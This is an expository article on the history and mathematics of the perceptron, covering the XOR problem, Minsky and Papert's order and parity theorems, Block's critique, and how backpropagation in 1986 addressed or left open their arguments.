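# The XOR problem, Minsky and Papert's Perceptrons, and the first neural network winter

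## What a perceptron is and why XOR defeats the simplest one

*Perceptrons* is a 1969 mathematics book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It analyzes an early kind of neural network, a machine made of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. According to the popular story, Minsky and Papert showed that such networks cannot compute XOR ("exclusive or"), a function that takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1. In this story, researchers and funders then gave up on neural networks until the 1980s.

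Olazaran's doctoral thesis, *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991), draws on interviews with many of the people involved. It quotes a typical version of the story from 1988, in which a "dry spell" lasted until the early 1980s. The story mixes mathematics with history, which need different evidence. What did Minsky and Papert prove, and about which machines? Did the training methods of the 1980s answer their arguments? Did the book cause the decline, or was the decline already under way when it came out?

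People call that decline the neural network winter, which here means the period from the late 1960s to the early 1980s when neural networks had little funding and few researchers. The term doesn't cover artificial intelligence as a whole. Symbolic AI, the rival approach that builds intelligence from explicit rules and symbol manipulation, dominated the field in those years.

### The device

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, first described the perceptron in 1957 as a model of the brain. He used the word for a family of networks, some with loops or several trained layers. In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert gave the word a narrower meaning, which is the one that matters for XOR.

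Their perceptron has a retina, a grid of input points that are each on or off. It also has a fixed set of features, which they call partial predicates. Each feature is 1 or 0 depending on the figure on the retina: one feature might be 1 when a particular point is on, another when three particular points are all on. If the features are φ₁ to φₙ, and each has a weight w, the perceptron's output is 1 when

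w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ > t

and 0 otherwise, where t is the threshold. Training changes the weights and the threshold. The features stay as they are.

Minsky and Papert use the example of a seesaw with seven equally spaced points, some of which hold a pebble. Feature i is 1 if point i holds a pebble, and its weight is i − 4, so weights run from −3 at the left end to +3 at the right. The perceptron adds the weights of the points with pebbles, and each weight serves as a piece of evidence. With a threshold of 0, the output is 1 exactly when the seesaw tips to the right.

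A device like this is a single-layer network because it has one layer of trained weights. The connections from the retina to the features don't count, since they never change. Older texts can confuse a modern reader because Rosenblatt, as Olazaran explains, counted layers of units, so he called the same device a "three-layer" perceptron.

### XOR with two inputs

The simplest perceptron of all has no features except the raw inputs. Give it two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and ask for XOR. The four possible cases put four demands on the weights and the threshold:

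- (0,0) must give 0. The weighted sum is 0, so t must be at least 0.
- (1,0) must give 1, so w₁ must exceed t.
- (0,1) must give 1, so w₂ must exceed t.
- (1,1) must give 0, so w₁ + w₂ must not exceed t.

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2t. Since t is at least 0, 2t is at least t, so w₁ + w₂ > t, which contradicts the last condition. So no choice of weights and threshold can compute XOR, and better training cannot help.

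The same argument can be shown geometrically, with the four inputs as the corners of a square. The weights and threshold define a straight line, with output 1 on one side and output 0 on the other. The two corners where XOR is 1 are diagonally opposite, so no straight line separates them from the other two. This is why XOR is called not linearly separable. AND, which is 1 only for (1,1), is linearly separable, because weights of 1 and 1 with a threshold of 1.5 separate that corner from the other three.

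Adding one hidden unit, a unit between the inputs and the output, lets the network compute XOR. The hidden unit receives both inputs with weights of 1 and has a threshold of 1.5, so it computes AND, firing only for (1,1). It connects to the output with a weight of −2. The inputs keep their direct connections to the output, each with a weight of 1, and the output's threshold is 0.5.

| Input | Hidden unit | Sum at the output | Output |
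|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0,1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1,0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1,1) | 1 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | 0 |

The hidden unit in this example doesn't need training. With fixed weights, it is just one more feature, "both points are on", of a perceptron with a single trained layer. A perceptron can therefore compute XOR if one of its features depends on both points, contrary to the popular story. The proof of impossibility covers only perceptrons whose features depend on one point each. Rosenblatt's perceptrons were not of that kind. According to Olazaran, each feature in many of the systems Rosenblatt studied typically had connections from about ten retinal points.

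Rosenblatt (1962) had proved a much more general result in *Principles of Neurodynamics*. For any retina of on/off points, there is a perceptron that can represent every possible classification of the figures on it. The construction gives each possible figure its own feature. That feature receives +1 from every point that is on in the figure and −1 from every point that is off, and its threshold equals the number of points that are on, a sum that only the exact figure reaches. A weight of +1 or −1 from the feature to the output then assigns the figure to either class.

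This solution is impractical because a retina of 20 by 20 points has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible figures, a number with 121 digits. Rosenblatt himself called it "clearly uneconomical and of little practical interest." He also left it to the reader to check that a device with the inputs wired straight to the output cannot represent every classification. XOR is the smallest example of a classification that such a device cannot represent. The serious question was how large and how numerous the features have to be, which is the subject of Minsky and Papert's general theorems.

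### The learning rule

What made the perceptron exciting was that it could find its own weights. Rosenblatt's error-correction rule works on one example at a time. If the output is right, change nothing. If the output is 0 and should be 1, add a fixed amount to the weight of every feature that is active. If the output is 1 and should be 0, subtract that amount from the same weights. In symbols, the change to a weight is

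η × (wanted output − actual output) × feature,

where η is the size of the step. The threshold can learn in the same way. One replaces it with a bias, a weight on an extra input that is always on, and the output is then 1 when the whole sum, bias included, exceeds 0.

Rosenblatt's convergence theorem states that if some set of weights solves the problem, the rule will find a solution after finitely many corrections. This holds for any starting weights and any order of examples, as long as every example keeps recurring. Olazaran recounts that Minsky later told the *New Yorker* he had not believed the theorem at first and admired Rosenblatt for guessing a result so hard to prove.

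The proof now in use treats the weights and bias as a vector w, and each example, with its always-on input, as a vector x. Suppose that some vector u of length 1 solves the problem with a margin γ, meaning that the sum u·x is at least γ for every example that should give 1 and at most −γ for every other. (With finitely many examples, shifting the bias slightly gives any solution such a margin.) Training starts from w = 0 and takes steps of size 1. Each correction adds x to w when the answer should have been 1 and subtracts x when it should have been 0, so it raises u·w by at least γ. After k corrections, u·w is at least kγ.

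Each correction also adds at most R² to the squared length of w, where R is the length of the longest example, because a correction happens only when w puts the example on the wrong side or on the boundary. After k corrections, the length of w is therefore at most R√k. Since u has length 1, u·w cannot be greater than the length of w. Hence kγ ≤ R√k, so k is at most R²/γ².

The rule learns AND, as the theorem guarantees. Suppose both weights and the bias start at zero, the step size is 1, and each pass takes the cases in the order 00, 01, 10, 11. The rule makes its tenth and last correction in the fifth pass. The weights are then 2 and 1, the bias is −2, and all four answers are right.

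For XOR there is no u, so the proof cannot begin. The same procedure goes like this:

| Pass | Input | Sum | Output | Wanted | w₁, w₂, bias afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 | 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| 1 | 11 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1, 1, 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0, 1, 2 |
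| 2 | 11 | 3 | 1 | 0 | −1, 0, 1 |
| 3 | 00 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1, 0, 0 |
| 3 | 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1, 1, 1 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0, 1, 2 |
| 3 | 11 | 3 | 1 | 0 | −1, 0, 1 |

The third pass ends with the weights and bias it started from, so every later pass repeats it. By then the perceptron gets all four cases wrong, and each correction undoes the others. An untrained perceptron with fixed weights of 1 and 1 and a bias of −0.5 does better, getting three of the four right.

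Minsky and Papert thought that people relied too much on the convergence theorem, even where it does apply. A real machine has only finitely many settings of its weights, so trying every setting would also find a solution eventually. The rule's value therefore depends on how much faster it is than such a search, and they reported geometrically interesting cases in which the learning time grows faster than exponentially with the size of the retina.

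### The 1958 announcement and the Mark I

Rosenblatt and the Office of Naval Research, which was funding the work, introduced the perceptron to the press in Washington in July 1958. No perceptron machine existed yet, so Rosenblatt simulated one on the Weather Bureau's IBM 704, a large digital computer. In the demonstration, squares appeared at random on the left or right of a field, and the program had to identify which side each was on. It was correct for 97 squares out of 100.

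This is a very easy problem for a perceptron. It is close to the seesaw: positive weights for points on the right and negative weights for points on the left would be enough, with no other features. Olazaran adds that the program was not recognizing squares, because Rosenblatt's perceptron grouped figures by how much they overlapped on the retina, regardless of shape. If the demonstration had mixed squares and triangles of similar size on both sides, the program could not have told them apart.

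The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the eventual computer to walk, talk, see, write, "reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence." It also reported a prediction that future models would recognize people, call them by name, and translate speech from one language to another. Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning* applies another *Times* headline from July 1958, "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself," to the Mark I, but Rosenblatt's group had not yet built that machine and had only the simulation.

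In his 1962 book, Rosenblatt blamed the newspapers, which he compared to "a pack of happy bloodhounds," for some of the hostility other scientists felt toward the project. The headlines were sensational, as he said, and one Oklahoma paper announced a Frankenstein monster. But Rosenblatt was partly responsible too. In the summer of 1958, when those headlines appeared, he promised readers of his laboratory's own magazine that they would soon see a machine that could perceive and identify its surroundings "without any human training or control" (Rosenblatt, 1958).

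The *Mark I Perceptron Operators' Manual* (Hay, Lynch and Smith, 1960) describes a machine with a camera of 400 light sensors in a 20 by 20 array, 512 association units (Rosenblatt's name for the features) and eight response units, which gave the outputs. The sensors were wired to the association units effectively at random. Each trained weight was the position of a potentiometer, a variable resistor turned by a small electric motor.

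To train the machine by error correction, an operator showed it a picture, noted which response units were wrong and set a switch for each one. Current then flowed back to the motors of the active association units. The motors turned at about a sixteenth of a revolution per minute on full voltage, while the operator checked every few seconds whether the answer had changed.

### XOR before the book

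Specialists knew about the XOR problem long before Minsky and Papert's book appeared in 1969. Hawkins (1961) reviewed networks that learned to recognize patterns in *Self-Organizing Systems*, and Olazaran quotes a passage from it explaining that a single layer can realize AND but XOR needs intermediate units.

Hawkins called the limits of single-layer networks "extremely severe," and not only because of XOR. As the number of inputs grows, the share of logical functions that one layer can compute approaches zero. With two inputs, 14 of the 16 possible functions are linearly separable, all except XOR and its negation. With three inputs, 104 of 256 are, and with four, 1,882 of 65,536, or about 3 percent.

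Hawkins also knew that more layers would solve the problem, since a network with enough of them can compute any logical function. But the error-correction rule requires the correct output for each unit it trains, and nobody knew how to determine that for a hidden unit. Hawkins wrote that no one had discovered general criteria for training the intermediate layers.

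## What Minsky and Papert proved

Hawkins and others wanted to train networks with more layers. Minsky and Papert instead asked what a perceptron with one trained layer can compute with the best possible weights. By the convergence theorem, the learning rule finds suitable weights whenever they exist, so the open question was when they exist. In *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* (1967), a conference paper with early versions of the book's main theorems, they remarked that the large perceptron literature seemed to contain nothing on this question. They also circulated parts of the book before publication. *Linear Separation and Learning* (1968) is an MIT memo made from the page proofs of chapter 12.

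### Why the features need a limit

With no limit on its features, a perceptron can compute any function. Rosenblatt's construction does this with one feature for each possible figure. An even simpler way is to make the desired function itself a feature and give every other feature a weight of 0. Minsky and Papert concluded that there is little to say about perceptrons in general, so they studied perceptrons with restricted features.

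The restrictions capture what people liked about the perceptron. Each feature should be a small test on a small part of the picture, all the tests should run in parallel, and a simple vote should combine the results. Minsky and Papert asked which questions about a whole figure can be answered by a vote on local evidence.

There are two natural ways to define "local". One is to require that the points each feature depends on all lie within a fixed distance of each other, as in a diameter-limited perceptron. The other is to limit the number of points but let them lie anywhere on the retina. The second definition leads to the book's central concept, order. The order of a function is the smallest number k for which a perceptron can compute it using features that each depend on at most k points.

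XOR has order 2 because, as the previous section showed, one-point features alone cannot compute it, but adding the feature "both inputs are on" is enough. With a weight of 1 for each input and −2 for the pair, the sum for m active inputs is 2m − m², which is 1 when m = 1 and 0 when m = 0 or 2.

A fixed order of 2 is no great obstacle. The theorems are about how the order changes as the retina grows, and XOR is ambiguous here because it is the two-point case of two different functions. The first is "exactly one point is on". Its order stays at 2 because the weights above compute it on a retina of any size. With m active points there are m(m − 1)/2 active pairs, so the sum is still 2m − m², which is positive only for m = 1. The second function is parity, "an odd number of points are on", which has the largest possible order.

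### The parity theorem

Minsky and Papert proved that parity on a retina of n points has order n, which means that any perceptron computing it must have at least one feature that depends on all n points.

The proof first replaces the perceptron's features with simpler ones called masks. A mask is 1 when all the points in some set are on, and 0 otherwise. Any feature that depends on k points is a weighted sum of masks on those points. For example, "point 1 is on and point 2 is off" is x₁(1 − x₂), which multiplies out to x₁ − x₁x₂. So any perceptron that computes parity with features of at most k points can be rewritten to use only masks of at most k points.

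The next step is the group invariance theorem. Parity depends only on how many points are on, so if you shuffle the points of the retina, and the weights with them, the new perceptron still computes parity. Suppose we average the weights over all possible shuffles. For a figure with an odd number of points, every shuffled perceptron has a sum above the threshold, so the average is above it too. For an even number, every sum is at or below the threshold, and so is the average. The averaged perceptron therefore also computes parity, and it gives all masks of j points the same weight, aⱼ.

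This turns a problem about pictures into one about a single number. A figure with m active points activates m(m − 1)/2 masks of two points, m(m − 1)(m − 2)/6 masks of three points, and so on. The sum is

P(m) = a₀ + a₁m + a₂m(m − 1)/2 + … ,

a polynomial in m of degree at most k. (The constant a₀ belongs to the empty mask, which is always 1.)

P(m) has to be above the threshold for odd m and at or below it for even m. As m runs from 0 to n, P(m) crosses the threshold n times. (If P(m) equals the threshold at some even m, raising the threshold slightly puts P(m) strictly below it there.) A polynomial of degree k can cross a level at most k times, so k is at least n. And k cannot be more than n, since there are only n points.

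For n = 2, the polynomial 2m − m² rises above the threshold and then falls back below it, which a straight line cannot do. To compute parity over the Mark I's 400 sensors, a perceptron would need a feature connected to all 400. Minsky and Papert showed that if all its features are masks, it needs a mask for every nonempty set of points.

A machine that reads the points one at a time avoids this problem. It needs one bit of memory, which it flips each time it reads a point that is on.

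Combining low-order functions can also produce a high-order one. Suppose the retina is divided into two equal regions, and the question for each is whether more than half its points are on. Each question has order 1, but the order of "yes to both" grows without limit as the retina grows, as does that of "yes to at least one". The book's proof of this AND/OR theorem had a gap. It used one pair of functions for "and" and another for "or", but did not show that a single pair would work for both. *The AND/OR Theorem for Perceptrons* (Bruce and Easdown, 1992) repaired the proof and extended the result to more than two functions.

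### Connectedness

Connectedness, whether all parts of a figure are joined, is much closer than parity to what people wanted a pattern recognizer to detect. Minsky (1961) had already written that perceptrons with random connections could probably never recognize "the class of figures having two separated parts". Olazaran quotes Minsky and Papert as later recalling that it took them many months to turn this strong intuition into a formal proof.

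The proof for diameter-limited perceptrons is short. It needs four figures, which can each consist of three long horizontal bars with a short vertical link at each end. Each link joins the middle bar to either the top or the bottom bar. The bars are so long that no feature depends on points at both ends.

| Left link | Right link | Connected? | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| to top | to top | no | S |
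| to bottom | to top | yes | S + A |
| to top | to bottom | yes | S + B |
| to bottom | to bottom | no | S + A + B |

Here S is the sum for the first figure, A is the change from moving the left link, and B is the change from moving the right link. When both links move, the changes add up because each feature is affected by at most one of them. The sum must be no greater than the threshold for the first figure and above it for the second and third, so A and B are both positive. But then S + A + B is also above the threshold, so whatever its weights, the perceptron classifies the last figure as connected even though its top bar is loose. This is the same contradiction as in XOR, with the two links as the inputs.

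The same argument shows that a diameter-limited perceptron can't tell whether a figure consists of exactly one point. A perceptron of order 2 can, because the pairs of points it examines may be far apart. Proving that perceptrons of limited order can't recognize connectedness therefore requires a separate argument.

That proof uses figures with 2m + 1 rows, in which every odd-numbered row is completely filled and the m rows in between can contain any points. Such a figure is connected exactly when each of these m rows has at least one active point to bridge the gap. Shuffling points within a row doesn't change whether the figure is connected, so averaging works as before, and the sum becomes a polynomial of degree at most k in x₁, …, xₘ, the numbers of active points in the m rows.

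Set xᵢ = (s − (2i − 1))² and let s run through 0, 1, 2, …, 2m. If s is even, every xᵢ is at least 1 and the figure is connected. If s is odd, one row is empty and the figure is disconnected. The polynomial has degree at most 2k in s, and it must cross the threshold 2m times, so k is at least m.

Each row needs 4m² points to leave room for these values, which makes about 8m³ points in all. The order of connectedness therefore grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of points. In a note added in proof, Minsky and Papert raised this bound to the square root. On a torus, a retina whose opposite edges join up, they found that the order grows in proportion to the number of points, with a factor of 1/12 in the narrow case they worked out. At that rate, a 100 by 100 torus would require a feature that depends on over 800 points. This fits their example, in which a perceptron for connectedness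 on such a retina needs features that each depend on "many hundreds of points".

Convexity has order at most 3, although it seems like a similar property. A figure fails to be convex exactly when there are three points in a line with the outer two on and the middle one off. A perceptron can use one feature to check each such triple for this pattern, and reject the figure if any feature is active. The outline of a circle has order at most 4, because three points determine a circle and a fourth can be checked against it. Minsky and Papert warned against reading too much into such results, because the number of features can be enormous and a slight change in the definition of the pattern can ruin the method.

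Minsky and Papert thought connectedness was different because it is a serial problem, where the next thing to look at depends on what came before. Their program for it scans the retina and traces the edges of the figure, storing only two positions at a time. For a 100 by 100 retina, that takes about 27 bits.

### How large the weights get

Even a perceptron with all the features it needs may require very large weights. One solution for parity using masks gives each single point a weight of 1, each pair −2, each triple 4, each set of four −8, and so on, with the weight doubling in size and changing sign at each step. Minsky and Papert proved that the weights cannot grow more slowly for a given gap between the odd and even sums. If the gap is 1, the mask that covers all 400 points of the Mark I's retina would have a weight of magnitude at least 2³⁹⁹.

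The learning rule changes a weight by a fixed step each time, and this mask is active for only one figure, the completely filled retina. With steps of 1, the trainer would have to show that figure at least 2³⁹⁹ times. Storing the weights would also take about twice as much memory as listing all the figures with an even number of points.

Some problems require a wider range of weights than parity does. According to Minsky and Papert, the ratio between the largest and smallest weights can grow faster than exponentially with the number of points, so beyond about 20 points no simple analogue device could store the whole range.

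Sundgot and Gulliksen later proved in *The Perceptron Algorithm* that the learning rule can be this slow even when the features are the raw inputs. They constructed a problem with 31 inputs and 32 examples that the rule needs at least 2⁵⁰ corrections (about a million billion) to solve, whatever the order of the examples. Their construction also refutes a conjecture in Minsky and Papert's book. Minsky and Papert had an example in which the weights grow exponentially, like the Fibonacci numbers, and guessed that nothing worse could happen in this simple case.

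These results were a bigger problem for the hardware of the 1960s than they would be for a modern computer. A digital machine can store a weight to one part in many millions, which a motor-driven potentiometer can't, and Sundgot and Gulliksen point out more efficient algorithms for finding the weights. Faster arithmetic doesn't help with computing parity from masks, though, because the number of masks grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

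### Gamba perceptrons and the "sterile" extension

These results assume fixed features that each depend on few points. Minsky and Papert also considered Gamba perceptrons, named after the Italian researcher Augusto Gamba, who built machines of this type. Each feature of a Gamba perceptron is a threshold unit that can receive a weighted connection from every point on the retina. In modern terms, a Gamba perceptron is a network with one hidden layer.

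Parity is easy for such a machine. The first hidden unit fires if more than 0 points are on, the second if more than 1 are on, and so on, and their output weights alternate between +1 and −1, starting with +1. If m points are on, the first m units fire, and their output weights add up to 1 when m is odd and 0 when m is even. A 400-point retina needs 400 hidden units and no large weights. Minsky and Papert published this solution two years before the book.

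They did not expect such successes to go much further. They were "quite certain" that deeper geometric properties would remain out of reach, and they conjectured that the number of hidden units needed for connectedness would approach the number of closed curves one can draw on the retina. They had no proof, and they admitted that they didn't understand these machines well and that their methods did not carry over. Order is no help when every feature can depend on every point, and they had found no way to apply the averaging trick to the inner weights.

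In a 1971 report to their funders, Minsky and Papert wrote that virtually nothing was known about what Gamba machines could compute, and that they believed these machines could do little more than a low-order perceptron. This belief is hard to reconcile with their own Gamba-machine solution for parity, a function of the highest possible order.

The most quoted remark on multilayer networks, from the last chapter of the 1969 book, is also an opinion. Minsky and Papert saw no reason to suppose that the perceptron's virtues, such as its learning theorem, would carry over to many layers. They called it an important research problem to "elucidate (or reject)" their "intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile," and said that someone might still discover a powerful convergence theorem.

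The parity theorem only weakly constrains networks with more layers. The output unit takes a weighted sum of the last hidden units, so at least one of them must depend on every point, but with several layers it can do so indirectly. For example, small XOR networks can combine the points two at a time, then combine the results two at a time, and so on. Computing the parity of 400 points this way takes 399 XOR networks, and no unit needs more than three incoming connections.

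### Block's reply

H. D. Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt's, reviewed the book in 1970. He praised the mathematics but called the title "seriously misleading", because Minsky and Papert studied "a severely limited class of machines from a viewpoint quite alien to Rosenblatt's." The blog post *Minsky & Papert’s “Perceptrons”* (2017), which quotes the review, makes the same complaint.

Block also argued that the tests were unfair to a model of human perception. Nobody can see at a glance whether the number of dots in a newspaper photograph is odd or even. People cannot see connectedness at a glance either. The cover of the book shows two spiral patterns, one connected and one not, and it is nearly impossible to tell which is which by eye. Rosenblatt wanted to approximate human perception, so he was not disappointed by a machine that failed where people fail.

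This answer works well for parity but is weaker for connectedness. People can solve the cover puzzle by following the line with a finger, a serial procedure, so their failure at a glance is what Minsky and Papert's account would predict. The three-bar figures are easy to judge by eye, but no diameter-limited perceptron can classify them all correctly if its features are short compared with the bars. Rosenblatt took this kind of problem seriously too. In his 1962 book, quoted by Olazaran, he described separating a figure from its background and recognizing topological relations as "the most baffling impediments" on the way to abstract thinking.

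A better objection in defense of the perceptron is that the theorems require the right answer for every figure. A machine that recognizes printed letters can be useful even if it makes some errors, and a proof that it must fail on some figure doesn't establish how often it will fail.

Block also argued that the simple perceptron had only ever been a first step. Rosenblatt's book supports this, since it goes on to cover networks with more layers and with connections within a layer. But it also lists finding an efficient way to train the connections before the last layer among its unsolved problems.

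## What backpropagation answered and what it left open

A network with a hidden unit can represent XOR if it has the right weights, but Rosenblatt had no efficient way to train connections before the last layer. Backpropagation, which became widely known in 1986, efficiently computes how much each weight in the network contributed to the error, so that training can adjust every layer.

Minsky and Papert's theorems, the 1986 experiments, and the argument that followed addressed different questions that are easy to confuse. The theorems are about whether suitable weights exist. The experiments tested whether the training method finds them in very small networks, and the argument was mostly about whether it still finds them in a reasonable time when the problem gets bigger.

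### How it works

The perceptron's learning rule needs the correct output of every unit it trains, but nobody knows the correct output of a hidden unit. Backpropagation instead calculates how the final error would change if the hidden unit's output were slightly higher.

With a hard threshold, the answer is useless. A slight change in a weight usually leaves the unit's output exactly as it was, and now and then flips it. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, therefore used a smooth unit. It adds up its weighted inputs and its bias to get a sum s, and its output is

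σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ).

This curve rises gradually from 0 to 1 and passes through 0.5 at s = 0. Its slope is o(1 − o), where o is the output. The curve also has to bend, because a stack of layers whose outputs are plain weighted sums can compute only what a single such layer can. Terrence Sejnowski, who built one of the first applications, told Olazaran that replacing the step with a smooth curve looks like a small change but is mathematically "like night to day".

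For one example with wanted output t and actual output o, the error is

E = ½(t − o)².

Training moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces E, a procedure known as gradient descent. The chain rule of calculus gives the direction. A weight affects the error only through the sum of the unit it feeds, so its effect on E is its effect on that sum times the sum's effect on E. Its effect on the sum is just the output of the unit at the sending end. The sum's effect on E, with the sign reversed, is the receiving unit's error term, δ. Every weight then follows the same rule:

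change in weight = η × δ of the receiving unit × output of the sending unit,

where η is again the step size. For the output unit,

δ = (t − o) × o(1 − o).

For a hidden unit with output h,

δ = h(1 − h) × the sum of (outgoing weight × δ of the unit it leads to).

A hidden unit's error term depends only on error terms closer to the output, so the program starts at the output and works back. According to Rumelhart and colleagues, this backward pass takes about as much computation as the forward pass. By contrast, changing one weight at a time and rerunning the network to see the effect would take a separate forward pass for every weight.

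The factor o(1 − o) slows learning when an output is close to the wrong extreme. If the target is 0, an output of 0.99 gives a δ of only about −0.01, while an output of 0.5 gives −0.125.

### One pass in numbers

This example uses a network with two inputs, two hidden units A and B, and one output unit. The weights into A are both 0.5, and those into B are −0.5 and 0.5. The output unit receives A with a weight of 1 and B with a weight of −1. All biases are 0, and the learning rate η is 0.5. The input is (1,1), for which XOR is 0.

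| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Output of A | σ(0.5 + 0.5) | 0.7311 |
| Output of B | σ(−0.5 + 0.5) | 0.5 |
| Output of the network | σ(0.7311 − 0.5) | 0.5575 |
| Error E | ½ × (0 − 0.5575)² | 0.1554 |
| δ of the output unit | −0.5575 × 0.5575 × 0.4425 | −0.1375 |
| δ of A | 0.7311 × 0.2689 × 1 × (−0.1375) | −0.0270 |
| δ of B | 0.5 × 0.5 × (−1) × (−0.1375) | 0.0344 |

The output is too high. A pushes it up, so A gets a negative error term. B pushes it down, so B gets a positive one. The updates are:

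| Weight | Before | Change | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| First input to A | 0.5 | 0.5 × (−0.0270) × 1 = −0.0135 | 0.4865 |
| Second input to A | 0.5 | −0.0135 | 0.4865 |
| Bias of A | 0 | −0.0135 | −0.0135 |
| First input to B | −0.5 | 0.5 × 0.0344 × 1 = 0.0172 | −0.4828 |
| Second input to B | 0.5 | 0.0172 | 0.5172 |
| Bias of B | 0 | 0.0172 | 0.0172 |
| A to output | 1 | 0.5 × (−0.1375) × 0.7311 = −0.0503 | 0.9497 |
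| B to output | −1 | 0.5 × (−0.1375) × 0.5 = −0.0344 | −1.0344 |
| Bias of output | 0 | 0.5 × (−0.1375) × 1 = −0.0688 | −0.0688 |

With the new weights, the same input gives 0.5218 instead of 0.5575, and the error falls to 0.1362. Training repeats this many times for all four cases.

Backpropagation would not learn XOR if every weight started at zero. Both hidden units would output 0.5 for every input, and so would the network. The errors for the two cases that should give 1 would cancel the errors for the two that should give 0. If the program added up the changes over all four cases before applying them, the weights would therefore stay at zero.

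If the network updates after each case, the weights do change, but A and B always receive the same changes and stay identical. Two identical hidden units can do no more than one, so without direct connections from the inputs to the output, the network still divides the square with a single straight line, which isn't enough for XOR. Rumelhart and colleagues pointed out that starting with equal weights always causes this problem, and they avoided it by starting with small random weights.

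### Where the method came from

Seppo Linnainmaa described the efficient backward calculation of derivatives in his 1970 master's thesis in Helsinki, as a way to analyze rounding errors. Control engineers had been using similar calculations since the 1960s. Paul Werbos developed his version, "dynamic feedback", for a 1974 Harvard thesis. He told Olazaran that in 1970 or 1971 he had shown Minsky how to apply it to neural networks. Minsky remembered the idea but considered it impractical, partly because computers were slow and partly because he expected such methods to get stuck. David Parker and Yann Le Cun independently arrived at similar methods by 1985. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams published theirs in the 1986 chapter and in a short *Nature* paper that year, *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*.

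### The 1986 experiments

Rumelhart and colleagues trained networks on XOR hundreds of times, using two designs. One had a single hidden unit plus direct connections from the inputs to the output, and the other had two hidden units and no direct connections. In one run with the first design, training took 558 passes through the four input combinations. The trained hidden unit came on when both inputs were off, whereas the AND unit in the textbook solution comes on when both are on.

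Training failed in only two runs, both with two hidden units. Both ended in the same local minimum, a state in which no small change to the weights reduces the error, although much better weights exist elsewhere. The network gave the right output for (0,0) and (1,0) but gave 0.5 for (0,1) and (1,1). Its second input switched on both hidden units, whose effects on the output then canceled out. After 6,587 presentations of each case, more training only made the weights larger. Increasing the step size from 0.25 to 0.5 was enough to escape this local minimum.

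Using more hidden units than the problem needs made training faster. Yves Chauvin, a student in the laboratory, found that the average number of presentations fell from about 245 with two hidden units to about 120 with 32. He also found that, in networks with eight hidden units, raising the step size from 0.1 to 0.75 reduced the number of presentations from about 450 to 68. Even larger steps made training unstable.

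Rumelhart and colleagues also trained networks on parity with two to eight inputs. With four inputs and four hidden units, one network needed 2,825 presentations of each of the 16 possible patterns. Its solution was essentially Minsky and Papert's counting solution for Gamba perceptrons, except that the number of hidden units that came on equaled the number of inputs that were off, rather than on. Rumelhart and colleagues had not thought of this solution before training produced it.

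Another task was to decide whether a row of six on/off inputs is symmetric about its middle. Training found a solution with only two hidden units, again more elegant than the researchers had expected. But symmetry is easy by Minsky and Papert's standard. A perceptron can check each mirrored pair separately and reject the row if any pair differs, so the problem's order is 2 however long the row is.

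Rumelhart and colleagues judged local minima to be rare, and binary addition was the only problem where they could reliably produce them. They admitted that the method was not guaranteed to find a solution whenever one exists, but said that in practice it succeeded "in virtually every case". They concluded that they had answered Minsky and Papert's challenge and that the pessimism about training multilayer machines was "misplaced".

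For XOR and small parity problems they were right, and the old objection that nobody knew how to train a hidden unit no longer held. But they had not found the "powerful convergence theorem" that Minsky and Papert had allowed for in 1969. The parity runs were also limited because each network trained on every possible pattern. Success meant that the network had fitted a complete table, and no unseen patterns remained to test it on.

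### The 1988 reply

Minsky and Papert published an expanded edition of *Perceptrons* in 1988, with a new prologue and epilogue. In the passages Olazaran quotes, they described backpropagation as merely one way to compute a gradient. It was still hill-climbing, their term for any method that improves a solution by small local steps. They wrote that hill-climbing had always worked on easy problems but almost always became impractical on large ones. In a narrow sense, backpropagation was even weaker than the perceptron's learning rule, which never fails when a solution exists.

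Minsky and Papert looked at the 45,200 presentations for four-input parity and asked, "Is this a good result or a bad result?" They argued that nobody could tell without knowing why it took so many. Papert asked the same about XOR, where 558 passes through four cases make 2,232 presentations. The complaint was fair, because a lookup table needs only one presentation of each of the 16 parity patterns, and a four-input run doesn't show what will happen with 40 inputs.

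Minsky later added, in a comment on an internet forum, that backpropagation had not refuted any theorem in the book, because almost all of the book is about whether suitable weights exist. He was correct, and he and Papert had written in the original introduction that their short proof about connectedness was not concerned with learning. But the theorems cover perceptrons with one trained layer and restricted features, so they do not apply to the networks of 1986.

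Minsky's comment went further and suggested that a multilayer network without loops could not recognize connectedness unless the number of layers was comparable to the number of points on the retina, though he said he had no decent proof. The claim is false. A network can first mark every pair of neighboring active points, then every pair joined by a path of up to two steps, then four, then eight, and so on. Each doubling needs only one layer of AND units and one of OR units, because two points are joined if some third point is joined to both. On a 100 by 100 retina, 14 doublings cover every possible path, so with one final check the network needs about 30 layers rather than 10,000.

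The doubling network is enormous because each AND layer needs a unit for every combination of three points, about a trillion in all. But its size grows as the cube of the number of points, whereas Minsky expected extra layers to require exponential growth. The 1988 edition also claimed that multilayer networks would be no better than perceptrons at recognizing connectedness, which is wrong too if the number of layers can grow with the retina. The construction gives no reason, however, to expect that backpropagation would find these weights.

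In 1988, Minsky and Papert kept to their "research conjecture" that no such procedure would work very well on large networks, except for problems "of low order in some appropriate sense". The quotation site Quotewise reproduces the passage.

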